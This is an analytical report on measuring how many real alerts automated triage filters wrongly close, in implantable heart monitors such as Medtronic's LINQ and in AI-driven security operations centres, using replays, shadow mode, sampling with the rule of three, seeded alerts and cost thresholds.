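Medtronic tested the filter on labelled recordings. Katapadi and colleagues give the results for the LINQ II, and Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* gives those for the Reveal LINQ:

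| Implant | Type of alert | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINQ II | Atrial fibrillation | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| LINQ II | Pause | 97.4% | 100% |
| Reveal LINQ | Atrial fibrillation | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Reveal LINQ | Pause | 78.4% | 99.9% |

At these rates, the filter on a Reveal LINQ would hide about one in 56 true atrial fibrillation alerts and one in 1,000 true pause alerts. The difference matters because a pause can explain a faint, while atrial fibrillation may explain a stroke.

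The test sets contained fewer distinct cases than their episode counts suggest. The 100% was measured on 2,766 LINQ II pause episodes, but these came from 382 patients, or about seven each, and one patient's episodes often resemble each other. The American regulator's clearance summary for the Reveal LINQ filter, reproduced in Innolitics' *Reveal LINQ Insertable Cardiac Monitor, LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor*, reports that the filter met its acceptance criteria but gives no miss rate.

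Medtronic (2023) reports that a second release of the filter, which it applied to all LINQ II implants in July 2023, removes 88.2% of false atrial fibrillation alerts, up from 74.1%. Citing "insights from 16,301 LINQ II ICM patients", it also says that the filter can save more than 400 hours a year for every 200 patients. That saving is a forecast. The conference abstract behind the announcement, *Impact of enhanced artificial intelligence on clinic burden from false alerts*, explains that the researchers took the filter's rates from earlier tests and projected them onto those patients, so the 16,301 patients provide no new evidence about how many true alerts the filter hides.

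### What others found in clinics

In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, by Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, trained physicians independently reviewed all 25,826 alerts that got through from 1,140 patients with monitors from four makers. They found that 56% of alerts were correct for the LINQ II with AccuRhythm, compared with 73% for Boston Scientific's monitor, 51% for Abbott's and 23% for Biotronik's.

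Medtronic's figures and the finding that 44% of the remaining alerts were false can both be right. For example, a group of implants might detect 100 true episodes of atrial fibrillation and 300 false ones. A filter that keeps 99% of the true alerts and removes 74.1% of the false ones, like the first release, would leave 99 true alerts and 78 false ones, so about 56% would be correct. The match with the observed 56% is partly luck, since the observed figure also covers types of alert that AccuRhythm doesn't filter. The recordings date from January 2022 to March 2023, before the second release.

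The study can't show how many true alerts the filter hid, because the physicians reviewed only the alerts that clinics received. A filter that hid half of the true alerts could still score well on this measure if it hid a larger share of the false ones.

An Italian study found much smaller reductions than Medtronic did. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) examined 800 patients with either of the two implants. The filter reduced false pause alerts by 62% and false atrial fibrillation alerts by only 33%. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose R wave was smaller than 0.4 millivolts. A clinic could check the size of the R wave during implantation and move the device if the signal is weak, which would prevent false alerts without hiding any alerts.

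*Use of artificial intelligence algorithms to reduce transmissions in implantable loop recorders* (Middeldorp, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 26 American centres. PaceMate, whose platform supplied the data, reported in a press release, *New Study in Heart Rhythm Highlights Significant Reductions in Alert Burden*, that the filter reduced episodes by 40% but alerts by only 20%. This is probably because one alert can contain several episodes. If the filter hides two of three episodes, a technician still has to open the alert. Alert counts are therefore a better guide to staff time than episode counts. Both reductions are smaller than the share of false alerts removed, because true alerts stay in the total.

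### The comparison across 140 American clinics

Katapadi and colleagues used records from Octagos Health, a company that screens heart-monitor alerts for clinics. They compared 6,109 patients who had a LINQ II with 13,211 who had other implants, none of which had a filter that hid alerts. They counted non-actionable alerts, meaning those that Octagos dismissed without forwarding to a clinician. These included false alerts, repeats and alerts for rhythms the patient's doctor already knew about.

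For a clinic with 600 patients, the LINQ II would produce 2,110 non-actionable alerts a year, 58.5% fewer than the 5,078 from the other implants. The researchers estimated that this reduction would save 559 staff hours and $29,470 a year.

That can't all be attributed to the filter, because the study compared different implants in different patients. The LINQ II is also a newer model than the Reveal LINQ, and the analysis didn't adjust for the patients' age or their reason for having a monitor. The closest comparison is with Medtronic's other implants, which would produce 4,295 non-actionable alerts a year in the same clinic, about twice as many as the LINQ II. Medtronic employed two of the authors and paid the journal's open-access fee.

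Boston Scientific's monitors produced the most non-actionable alerts in this study, 7,907 a year for 600 patients. Yet Kamsani and colleagues found that Boston Scientific's alerts were the most accurate of the four makers'. The studies covered different patients, but their different definitions could also explain the contrast. An alert about atrial fibrillation that the doctor already knows about counts as correct in Kamsani and colleagues' study but as non-actionable in this one.

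### Two percentages from Scotland

Alexander and colleagues compared alerts from the same 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals before and after Medtronic switched on AccuRhythm. Almost all the patients had a Reveal LINQ, and 440 had it because of fainting.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts before any filtering | 4,261 | 3,516 | −745 |
| Alerts hidden by AccuRhythm | 0 | 1,007 | +1,007 |
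| Alerts that staff viewed | 4,261 | 2,509 | −1,752 |

Staff viewed 41% fewer alerts in the second period (2,509, down from 4,261), but AccuRhythm hid only 29% of the alerts that arrived in that period (1,007 of 3,516). The 29% is the fairer measure of what the filter did, because the rest of the fall came from 745 fewer alerts arriving. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the fall in alerts viewed as 29%.

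A shorter second period may explain part of the missing 745. According to the paper, each period lasted 12 months and the filter started on 25 May 2025, but the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. If the patients' implants had kept producing alerts at the old rate, a second period of just under ten months would explain the whole difference.

The length of the period can't be the only factor, though, because the implants at two of the hospitals produced more alerts after the change than before. At one, staff viewed 147 alerts, up from 112, even though the filter hid 31. Implants in just 7% of the patients (about 31) produced more than 90% of the alerts, so adjusting the settings on a few of them could also lower the total by hundreds. Another 104 patients had implants that sometimes lost their connection, and a disconnected implant sends no alerts regardless of heart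 rhythm.

Alexander and colleagues estimate that hiding 1,007 alerts saved 185 to 218 hours of staff time. They calculated this from published reading times of 11 to 13 minutes per alert and did not time the staff.

The researchers did not report whether any of the 1,007 hidden alerts were true, and they did not assess what happened to the patients afterwards. Of the hidden alerts, 887 were for atrial fibrillation and 120 were for pauses, which matter most in people who faint. Reading all 1,007 would have used up the time saved, but reading a random sample of 100 would have taken only about 20 hours.

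### Adding a second filter

Because so many false alerts remain, companies now sell filters that screen the alerts the device makers' own filters let through. Implicity, which runs a monitoring platform for implants from several makers, has developed two.

Crespin and colleagues, some of whom work for Implicity, tested the first filter on 879 episodes from older Medtronic implants without AccuRhythm. At least two heart-rhythm specialists judged each episode, and they found 516 abnormal, 283 normal and 80 too distorted to interpret. The filter kept 509 of the 516 abnormal episodes (98.6%) and classified 215 of the 283 normal ones as normal (76%).

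The seven misses were all difficult cases in which a specialist had at first also called the rhythm normal. None was a pause, a slow rhythm or a ventricular tachycardia. The filter's design helps to explain this, because it checks separately for each kind of abnormality and classifies an episode as normal only if it finds none and also detects a normal rhythm. If it finds neither an abnormality nor a normal rhythm, it labels the episode an unspecified abnormality and leaves it open. Tsegai and colleagues put a similar requirement on their security agent, which couldn't close an alert merely because it had found nothing suspicious.

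Implicity's filter also leaves more to the clinic than AccuRhythm does. It suggests which episodes to read first, and the platform keeps filtered episodes in case someone needs them later. Biotronik's SmartECG only labels episodes it classifies as false detections, and clinicians still see every episode.

The newer Implicity filter works with implants from all four major makers. Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, report separate results for two groups of implants:

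| Implants | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|
| With a maker's AI filter | 61.6% | 98.3% |
| Without one | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The filter removes a smaller share of false alerts from the first group, probably because the maker's filter has already removed the easiest ones. In the second group, it would hide more than one true alert in 20, which is easy to overlook because Implicity (2026) highlights the 98.3%. The researchers also left out the 22% of episodes that the specialists couldn't interpret or classify with certainty, which a filter in daily use would have to handle.

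*Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared the newer filter in July 2026 as a second layer for alerts that remain after the manufacturer's filter. If the first filter keeps 99% of true alerts and the second keeps 98% of those it receives, together they keep 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so the share of true alerts hidden rises from 1% to about 3%.

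The calculation assumes that the two filters would make mistakes independently if tested on the same unfiltered alerts. This assumption makes little difference when both rates are this high. The pair would keep 98% of true alerts if the second filter would also have hidden every true alert that the first one hid, and 97% if they never made the same mistake. The assumption is hardly needed for Implicity, because Varma and colleagues measured the 98.3% on implants whose alerts had already passed through a maker's filter.

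A clinic considering a second filter should compare how many more true alerts it would hide with how much work it would save. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 true alerts and 3,000 false ones, the first filter removes 88.2% of the false alerts, the rate Medtronic reports for atrial fibrillation on the LINQ II, and the second removes 61.6% of those that remain.

| | True alerts left | False alerts left |
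|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| After the first filter | 990 | 354 |
| After the second filter | 970 | 136 |

The first filter removes 2,646 false alerts and hides 10 true ones. At 11.3 minutes per alert, that saves about 50 hours of reading for each true alert hidden. The second removes only 218 false alerts and hides 20 true ones, which saves about two hours of reading for each true alert hidden. A clinic might well accept the first trade-off but refuse the second.

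Many clinics may already use two layers of filtering without realizing it. In the study by Katapadi and colleagues, alerts from a LINQ II went through AccuRhythm and then through Octagos, which uses its own software and technicians to decide what a clinician sees. An independent heart specialist reviews a random sample of up to 15% of the alerts that reach Octagos. This review can catch mistakes by Octagos, but not true alerts that AccuRhythm has already hidden. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers may reduce sensitivity, and that nobody has data on how each layer performs before and after the others.

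### Reports of missed rhythms

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of medical devices that use AI, based partly on reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Some of the reports concerned a heart monitor that had allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats. Novyny.LIVE's *AI in medicine is harming people*, which summarises the investigation, names Medtronic's LINQ monitors and mentions missed rhythm disturbances and pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed sixteen cases and found only one event that the device had actually missed, with no harm to a patient. It attributed some of the others to display errors or user confusion.

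These reports are weak evidence in either direction. Reuters notes that FDA device reports may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish what caused a problem. When a report describes a missed rhythm, the implant itself could have failed to detect it, rather than the filter. And the finding that only one case was a true miss comes from the device's manufacturer.

A small number of reports also doesn't show that misses are rare, because someone can report a hidden alert only after learning about the event in another way, such as from a separate heart recording. Medtronic has projected the savings from the Reveal LINQ filter onto 104,315 patients. If each patient had one true atrial fibrillation alert a year, the company's own figure of 98.2% would imply about 1,900 hidden alerts annually. The bypass rules might let some of these through, but most of the rest would probably never be reported.

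### Wearable monitors and technicians

Wearable monitors, such as adhesive patches, can record every heartbeat for days or weeks. Technicians usually triage these recordings by selecting the parts that a doctor should see. The DeepRhythmAI study (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) compared an AI program with technicians on this task. The program missed fewer serious rhythms but produced more false positives.

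That comparison is closer to the decision a clinic faces than a test of the software alone. None of the clinic studies of AccuRhythm described here measured what staff overlooked, either before or after the filter was introduced.

Continuous recordings also make misses easier to find, because a rhythm that both the software and the technician overlook is still in the recording. An implant stores traces only of the episodes it detects or the patient marks, so nobody can review the others later. But when AccuRhythm hides an episode, the heart trace has already reached Medtronic's network, and a specialist with access to it could judge whether the filter was right.

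## Measuring how many real alerts are closed

A wrongly closed alert usually goes unnoticed because nobody opens it, whereas a needless escalation is discovered when someone opens the alert and finds nothing wrong. The wrongly closed alert stays in the records as harmless, which makes the triage layer look slightly better than it is. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe the same problem for a SOC as a whole. The team doesn't know which attacks came in, so it has no list of correct answers to check its work against.

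An operator can build such a list in five steps: replay old alerts, run the layer in shadow mode, review a random sample of closed alerts, insert seeded alerts, and trace later incidents back to alerts the layer closed. The first two steps come before the layer closes anything on its own.

### Why agreement with analysts isn't accuracy

The easiest figure to collect is how often the triage layer and the analysts reach the same verdict. When real alerts are rare, this agreement rate, like overall accuracy, can be high even if the layer closes every real alert. In the earlier example with 10 real alerts in 10,000, software that closes everything would agree with a perfect analyst 99.9% of the time.

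Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is also 99.9% in this example, so the software that closes everything gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't correct for the analyst's mistakes. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, had security engineers at Amazon Web Services label 794 test cases. The engineers had three to eight years of experience, yet pairs of them agreed on only 94.2% of the triage decisions (a kappa of 0.87). Begimher and colleagues also estimate from operational data that second-tier analysts catch about 85% to 90% of real incidents under time pressure. A layer that copied such an analyst perfectly would score 100% for agreement but miss 10% to 15% of real incidents. Improving the layer to catch some of those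 incidents would lower its agreement score.

### Replaying past alerts

In a replay, the operator collects old alerts that a full investigation has traced to their true cause, gives them to the triage layer without the findings, and counts how many of the real ones it closes. An archive can supply more real alerts in an afternoon than a live queue does in months.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting the archive by date, for example tuning the layer on the oldest 70% of alerts and testing it on the newest 30%. The layer's lookups should also return only what was known when each alert arrived. Otherwise, a reputation service may list an address as malicious because of the attack that triggered the alert, which would reveal to the layer that the alert was real.

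Amazon's engineers re-created incidents using 129 patterns from records of past investigations. They built similar cloud systems and ran the attackers' steps on them to produce genuine logs. A language model wrote variations with other names, regions and times, and the engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic. The test had 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases. On average over ten runs, Amazon's agent escalated 85 of the harmless cases and closed 14 of the attacks. The counts by category below are calculated from the published rates.

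| Kind of case | Real attacks | Attacks closed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 135 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| Running malicious files | 54 | 2 | 3.7% |
| All | 475 | 14 | 2.9% |

The overall rate of 2.9% applies to this mix of attacks. A company whose real alerts came mostly from misconfigured systems should expect a rate closer to 6%. The cases are also based on only 129 patterns, so many of them are similar.

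An ordinary archive has a worse gap, because it doesn't identify attacks that nobody recognised. It may even label alerts from those attacks "harmless", so a layer that rightly escalates one is marked wrong. Famous breaches can provide test cases with a well-established history. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue for testing agents before they close alerts. But a language model may have read about a famous breach during training, so a team should add cases from its own unpublished records.

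Most research also goes no further than replays and simulations. Only 9 of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed used real SOC alerts or a deployed system.

### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the layer gives a verdict on every live alert while people still handle all of them. This exposes practical problems that a replay misses, such as slow searches, missing logs and alert types that the archive didn't contain. It also gives a realistic estimate of the review load.

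Analysts shouldn't see the layer's verdict before they decide. Even then, the comparison finds only some of the layer's misses, because it leaves out real alerts that the analysts don't recognise. Suppose 300 real alerts arrive in a month and the analysts recognise 270 of them, or 90%, the top of Amazon's estimate. If the layer would have closed 8 of those 270, its miss rate appears to be 3%. If it would also have closed the 30 that the analysts missed, its actual miss rate would be 38 of 300, or 12.7%. This is a real risk with a classifier trained on the analysts' own decisions, such as AACT.

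A senior analyst can recover part of the difference by reviewing the alerts that the analysts closed but the layer would have escalated, some of which will be real. This review does not cover alerts that both dismissed.

The length of the trial should depend on how often real alerts occur. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the manual for a commercial triage product, gives the example of starting with critical alerts, reviewing the verdicts for a week and then extending the automation. At 10 real alerts a day, a one-week trial would include 70. If the layer escalated all 70, its true miss rate could still be about 4%, by the rule derived below. At one real alert a month, the week would probably contain none, and the trial would then give no information about misses.

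### Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts

Once the triage layer closes alerts by itself, someone has to review some of the closed alerts. Software should choose which ones, because reviewers tend to pick the alerts that look interesting.

*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes a daily inspection at Expel, a security company whose analysts triaged about 500 alerts a day. Software picked 20 of them at random from the day and night shifts, and an inspector checked each against a checklist. Expel took the sample size from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. A day passed if its sample had no more than four defects.

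That is a sensible way to check the quality of analysts' work, such as whether they took the right steps, but the sample is far too small to find rare misses. If analysts wrongly dismissed one real alert a day, a daily sample of 20 from 500 alerts would include it about one day in 25. Even a SOC that mishandled a tenth of its alerts would pass about 96% of its inspections.

### The rule of three

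Reviewers can calculate how much they learn from a clean sample, meaning one with no real alerts. Let p be the share of closed alerts that are real, and suppose reviewers read n closed alerts picked at random. Each alert has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np).

Now find the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

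e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Any higher p would make a clean sample even less likely. So if n sampled closures contain no real alert, the 95% upper bound on the share of real alerts among all closures is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the earlier example, the layer closes 9,000 alerts a day and 10 real alerts arrive each day. Suppose the reviewers draw their sample over several weeks and find nothing:

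| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the share that are real | Real alerts the layer could be closing per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | All 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 9,000 | 0.033% | 3 |
| 27,000 | 0.011% | 1 |

After 3,000 reviews of closed alerts find no real ones, an operator could truthfully claim a negative predictive value of at least 99.9%, but the layer might still be closing nine of every ten real alerts. The layer in the example closes four real alerts a day, and 3,000 reviews would find none about one time in four. Ruling out more than one miss a day takes about 27,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst.

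If the sample contains real alerts, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one real alert, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert they read. If they recognise only 85%, the bound has to be divided by 0.85.

The same arithmetic applies to heart monitors. Finding no true alerts in a review of 100 of the 1,007 alerts that AccuRhythm hid in Scotland is consistent with up to about 30 true alerts among all 1,007.

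Turning the result of a review into a miss rate also takes a count of the real alerts that reached analysts, the step at which AACT's published 1.36% becomes ambiguous:

Miss rate = missed ÷ (missed + real alerts that were escalated)

An operator knows how many of the alerts it escalated proved real, but not how many real alerts arrived in total. If 6 escalated alerts proved real in a day and the closed alerts might contain up to 9 more, the miss rate could be as high as 9 ÷ 15, or 60%.

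### Reviewing more of the risky closures

Closed alerts are more likely to be real where the layer's confidence was low, and missing a real one does more harm when it concerns an administrator's account or a patient with a history of dangerous heart rhythms. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the closed alerts into groups, called strata, and check a larger share of the alerts in groups where real ones are more likely or more harmful to miss. They still choose alerts at random within each group.

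The results then need reweighting. Each real alert found stands for as many closed alerts as there were for each one reviewed. Here is an invented month with 270,000 closures:

| Group | Closed | Reviewed | Weight | Real alerts found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 3,000 | 600 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Layer was unsure | 27,000 | 1,350 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| All others | 240,000 | 3,000 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
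| Total | 270,000 | 4,950 | | 5 | 70 |

The weight is the number of alerts closed divided by the number reviewed. Without it, the team would apply the raw rate of 5 real alerts in 4,950 reviewed closures to all 270,000 closures and estimate 273 misses, about four times the weighted estimate of 70. If 230 escalated alerts proved real in the same month, the estimated miss rate is 70 ÷ (70 + 230), or 23%.

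Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the group in which reviewers found no real alerts. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of its 240,000 closed alerts, or 240, could be real. Reviewing only the uncertain and high-consequence closures would therefore be a mistake. When a model closes a real alert with high confidence, the error falls in the large group that looks safe, and reviewers can find it only by continuing to sample that group.

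The group definitions need to be fixed before the review starts, and the software should record each closed alert's chance of being selected. Otherwise, nobody can calculate the weights later.

### Inserting seeded alerts

Random review is inefficient because nearly every alert the reviewers open is harmless. Seeding avoids this by putting alerts known to be real into the live stream and checking what happens to them. Rosso and colleagues compare their method with that of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Its physicists also look for rare events without knowing when one has occurred, and test themselves by injecting artificial signals.

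The SAIBERSOC software stores recordings of network traffic from different stages of attacks. It combines these recordings into a complete attack, rewrites the addresses to match the organisation's network, and plays the result into the monitoring sensors at a time the analysts don't know. The sensors raise alerts as they would for a real attack. Afterwards, the software compares the analysts' reports with the addresses it used.

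Rosso and colleagues tried this with 124 students in 63 small groups, each using one of two configurations of the same monitoring system. Each group faced two attacks, a noisy infection with the Mirai malware and a quieter break-in through the mail server Exim. The better configuration nearly doubled the share of groups that reported the Exim attack, from 9 of 32 to 17 of 31. For Mirai, the share rose only from 10 of 32 to 12 of 31, which could easily be chance. A test with Mirai alone would have suggested that the configuration hardly mattered.

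Seeding can bound the miss rate with far fewer alerts than random review, because every seeded alert is real and the rule of three applies directly. If the layer escalates all of 300 seeded alerts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. A random review of 300 closed alerts could not establish that bound.

The 1% holds only for attacks or heart rhythms like the seeds. Three hundred copies of one attack test little more than a single copy, since the layer will probably treat them all alike. Using ten seeds for each of 30 attacks is better, but ten are too few to estimate the miss rate for any one attack precisely. A layer that escalates all ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26% for that attack. Benchmarks of known attacks have the same limits. The 3.1% miss rate that Tsegai and colleagues measured for AIDA has a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 6.3%, and it applies mainly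 to scans of websites.

Several details decide whether a seed is a fair test:

- **Supporting evidence:** An agent will search the logs around an alert. If a team inserts only the alert, the searches find nothing, and the agent may close it for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real attack. Replayed network traffic fills the network logs, but the team also has to add the records that the target machine would have produced.
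- **Disguise:** Seeds shouldn't share a test account, an address range or a time of day that the layer could learn to recognise.
- **A private list:** Someone outside the triage team needs a list of the seeds, so that nobody shuts down a server over one and no seed enters the layer's training data.
- **The stage tested:** An inserted attack may fail to set off any detector. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't count as a miss by the triage layer.

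A hospital can insert recordings instead of attacks. For example, it could send a stored trace of ventricular tachycardia through the alarm software on a test bed, or add old recordings with known diagnoses to the stream from its implanted monitors under a test patient's name. Some of the recordings should be noisy, since a model that handles textbook examples well may fail on poor signals.

### Tracing incidents back to closed alerts

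After every confirmed intrusion, the team can list the machines, accounts and addresses involved, search for every alert on them, and look up what the layer did with each one. After a resuscitation, a hospital can check for alarms that were silenced in the preceding hours. A heart clinic can look through a patient's hidden recordings after a stroke or another faint.

Of the five steps, only this one finds misses known to have mattered. It also finds kinds of attack that nobody thought to seed, and each can become a new replay case.

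However, the evidence arrives late. *SAIBERSOC* puts the average time to detect an attack at several weeks to years, and *CORTEX* quotes an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A team that deletes its closed alerts after 90 days will often have none left to search when a breach is discovered. Teams should keep the alerts longer, along with the layer's reasons and search results, because the logs behind them may be gone by then.

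Tracing also gives only a minimum count. If the layer closes one alert from an attack and escalates another, the team will probably discover the attack and then the miss, but if it closes all of them, the team may never learn of the attack. Tracing is therefore least likely to find the most harmful misses, and a year in which it finds none doesn't show that the miss rate is low.

### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

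In August 2026, Stellar Cyber announced that its triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time in customer trials lasting 124 days. A reader would need to know much more than this agreement rate to infer anything about how many real alerts the software missed.

The published accounts disagree about how many alerts the software judged. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that the software closed 8,047 alerts, "64% of every verdict the software issued", and escalated 1,875. Those figures imply about 12,600 verdicts, 15% of which were escalations. But the company's release applies the 64% and 15% to all 138,475 alerts in the trials, which would mean about 88,600 closed alerts, eleven times the 8,047 in the article.

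The smaller number is more likely to be correct, because it comes from actual counts and is consistent with both percentages. The default settings described in the manual may explain the difference. The software automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, up to 560 a day, so most of the 138,475 alerts may never have received a verdict.

The software labelled the other alerts it judged, about 2,650, as informational and left them alone. No one was asked to review these either, so by the definition used here the software closed about 10,700 alerts in total, or 85% of those it judged.

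The 99.7% agreement on 12,600 verdicts leaves about 38 disagreements. This would be encouraging if analysts had judged every alert without seeing the software's verdict. In that case, even if all 38 disagreements were real alerts that the software had closed, it would have missed 38 of 1,913 real alerts, or 2%, by the analysts' own standard. Agreement is more informative here than in the example of 10 real alerts in 10,000, because the software escalated a much larger share of alerts.

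These accounts do not show that the analysts worked that way. The product displays its verdict and lets analysts override it. The manual recommends prioritizing alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, but also regularly reviewing those marked as false positives. If the company counted every unchanged verdict as agreement, closed alerts that nobody opened would raise the agreement figure. If 1% of the 10,700 closed alerts were real and went unread, the miss rate would be about 5%, but the agreement figure would still be 99.7%.

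The figure is also suspiciously high compared with the 94.2% agreement between Amazon's engineers. The alerts in the trials may have been easier, or analysts may have accepted the verdict they saw on the screen.

It isn't clear who did the measuring. The release calls the trials an "independent study" without naming an author, while another Stellar Cyber release describes the results as "Stellar Cyber efficiency data". Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) says customers submitted the underlying reports, but the outlet's article from the day before says customers received them. One heading in the release reads "15% of True Positives escalated", which taken literally would be a miss rate of 85%, but the company surely meant that 15% of verdicts were escalations.

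To work out a miss rate, a buyer would need these numbers:

- how many alerts received a verdict, and how many of those the software closed, including the informational ones
- how many closed alerts analysts examined, how the company selected them, and whether the analysts saw the verdict first
- how many of the examined closures were real
- how many of the 1,875 escalated alerts were real

The release refers readers to a full account of the trial's methods. If analysts had examined a random 1,000 of the 10,700 closures and found two real alerts, for example, they would have estimated about 21 misses in total. If all 1,875 escalations were real, the miss rate would then be 1.1%.

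Some vendors publish figures that come closer to measuring how many real alerts are closed. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports results on a held-out set of real alerts from Windows computers. At the confidence level meant for automatic closing, the model identified 64.8% of the false positives, and 98% of the alerts it labelled false positives were labelled correctly. The other 2% are possible misses. If the test set had equal numbers of false and real alerts, closing every alert with that label would miss about 1.3% of the real ones. With ten false alerts for each real one, it would miss about 13%. Publishing the test set's ratio of false to real alerts would show which estimate is closer.

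## Deciding which alerts may be closed without a person

A team can decide whether to close an alert by comparing the cost of reviewing it with the loss that a review would probably prevent. Suppose a review costs c. The alert has a chance p of being real, a reviewer would recognise a real one with probability d, and missing it would cause a loss L. The expected costs are:

- Close without review: p × L
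- Review: c + p × (1 − d) × L

The second line includes a loss because reviewers miss some real alerts too. Closing is cheaper when p × L is less than c + p × (1 − d) × L, which simplifies to:

p × d × L < c

### Two losses and two limits

The highest acceptable p is c ÷ (d × L). With a review cost c of $20 and d = 0.9, the top of the range that Begimher and colleagues estimate for analysts under time pressure, this limit is about $22 ÷ L. By the rule of three, a team needs about 3 ÷ p clean reviews to show that a class of alerts is below the limit.

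| Loss from one miss | Highest p for closing | Clean reviews needed | Cost of those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.44% (1 in 225) | 675 | $13,500 |
| $2 million | 0.0011% (1 in 90,000) | 270,000 | $5.4 million |

If reviewers recognise only 90% of the real alerts in the sample, the counts rise to 750 and 300,000. Both counts are three times L ÷ c, so showing that a class is safe to close costs about three times the loss from a single miss.

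Proof for the $2 million class is rarely worth collecting. If the class produces ten alerts a day, collecting 300,000 reviews would take 82 years, while having a person read all ten costs $200 a day. Excluding such a class from automatic closing makes more sense than having a model score it.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses nearly the same rule but assumes that a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm. Its cut-off is therefore 1 ÷ 11, or 9.09%. At $20 per review, a missed attack would cost just $200. On a public set of network records, one classifier with the usual 50% cut-off missed 27,400 attacks and escalated 12,034 harmless records. With corrected probabilities and the 9.09% cut-off, it missed 77 attacks and escalated 18,007 harmless records. The analysts in this test were simulated, and attacks were far more common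 than in a SOC's queue.

### How much a reviewer would catch

The value of d depends on what the reviewer sees first. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Every queue included one malicious email to which Bono had attached a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Of the analysts who worked without the triage agent, 17% missed this email (about 9 of 52), compared with 46% of those who saw the agent's verdict (about 26 of 56).

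Seeing the agent's verdict lowered the rule's d from 0.83 to 0.54. For a $5,000 loss and a $20 review, that raises the limit on p from 0.48% to 0.74%. Bono, an employee of Microsoft, which sells the agent, concludes that people gain little by reviewing emails the agent labels harmless, and that the agent should close them itself.

A team could instead hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided, which would keep d near 0.83. Reviewers who saw the verdict first still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly dismissed (d = 0.54). In the trial, one in 20 of the emails marked harmless was malicious. At those rates, closing these emails unread is cheaper than reviewing them only if a missed malicious email costs less than 37 times as much as a review, and a stolen password could easily cost more.

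The agent itself made no mistakes on the 93 original emails, which is better than the false verdicts suggest. But only 11 of those emails were malicious, so its true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

### When the numbers are uncertain

A team may not know whether a missed attack would cost $50,000 or $500,000, but it can use the rule to calculate the break-even loss. If sampling has shown that at most 0.1% of a class of alerts is real, closing them without review is cheaper as long as a miss costs less than about $22,000. Judging whether a miss would cost more or less than that is easier than estimating its exact cost. A hospital can ask how many alerts staff should be willing to read to avoid missing one real one, which is roughly L ÷ c. This is still a value judgement, but clinicians can make it without assigning a dollar value to a missed stroke.

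L is also an average, so it can obscure rare disasters. If one miss in 400 costs $2 million and the rest cost nothing, the average is $5,000. When the expensive cases share a visible feature, such as the server involved, alerts with that feature belong in a separate class.

Model probabilities are least reliable near zero, where the limits for serious losses lie. Calibration adjusts a model's scores so that, for example, about 1% of the alerts it scores at 1% are real. To calibrate scores near one in 90,000, a team would need an enormous number of alerts with known outcomes. A language model's stated confidence is no substitute for calibration. In the mail-login example that Tsegai and colleagues give, AIDA's first model reported 95% confidence in a wrong verdict.

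Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safeguard that escalates uncertain alerts, which they define as those with a probability between 45% and 55%. These alerts are far above the 9.09% cut-off and would be escalated anyway, so the safeguard never changes a decision. To make a difference, it would need to cover alerts just below the cut-off. A team can largely avoid relying on exact scores by using them only to sort alerts into groups. It can then estimate p for each group from a random sample and compare the estimate's upper bound with the limit.

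A full queue raises the cost of a review, because reading one alert means leaving another unread. Suppose the unread alert has a 0.2% chance of being real and missing it would cost $50,000. With d = 0.9, reading it would prevent an average loss of $90. Reviewing the first alert therefore costs $90 instead of $20. If missing the first alert would cost $5,000, the probability below which it may be closed without review rises from 0.44% to 2%.

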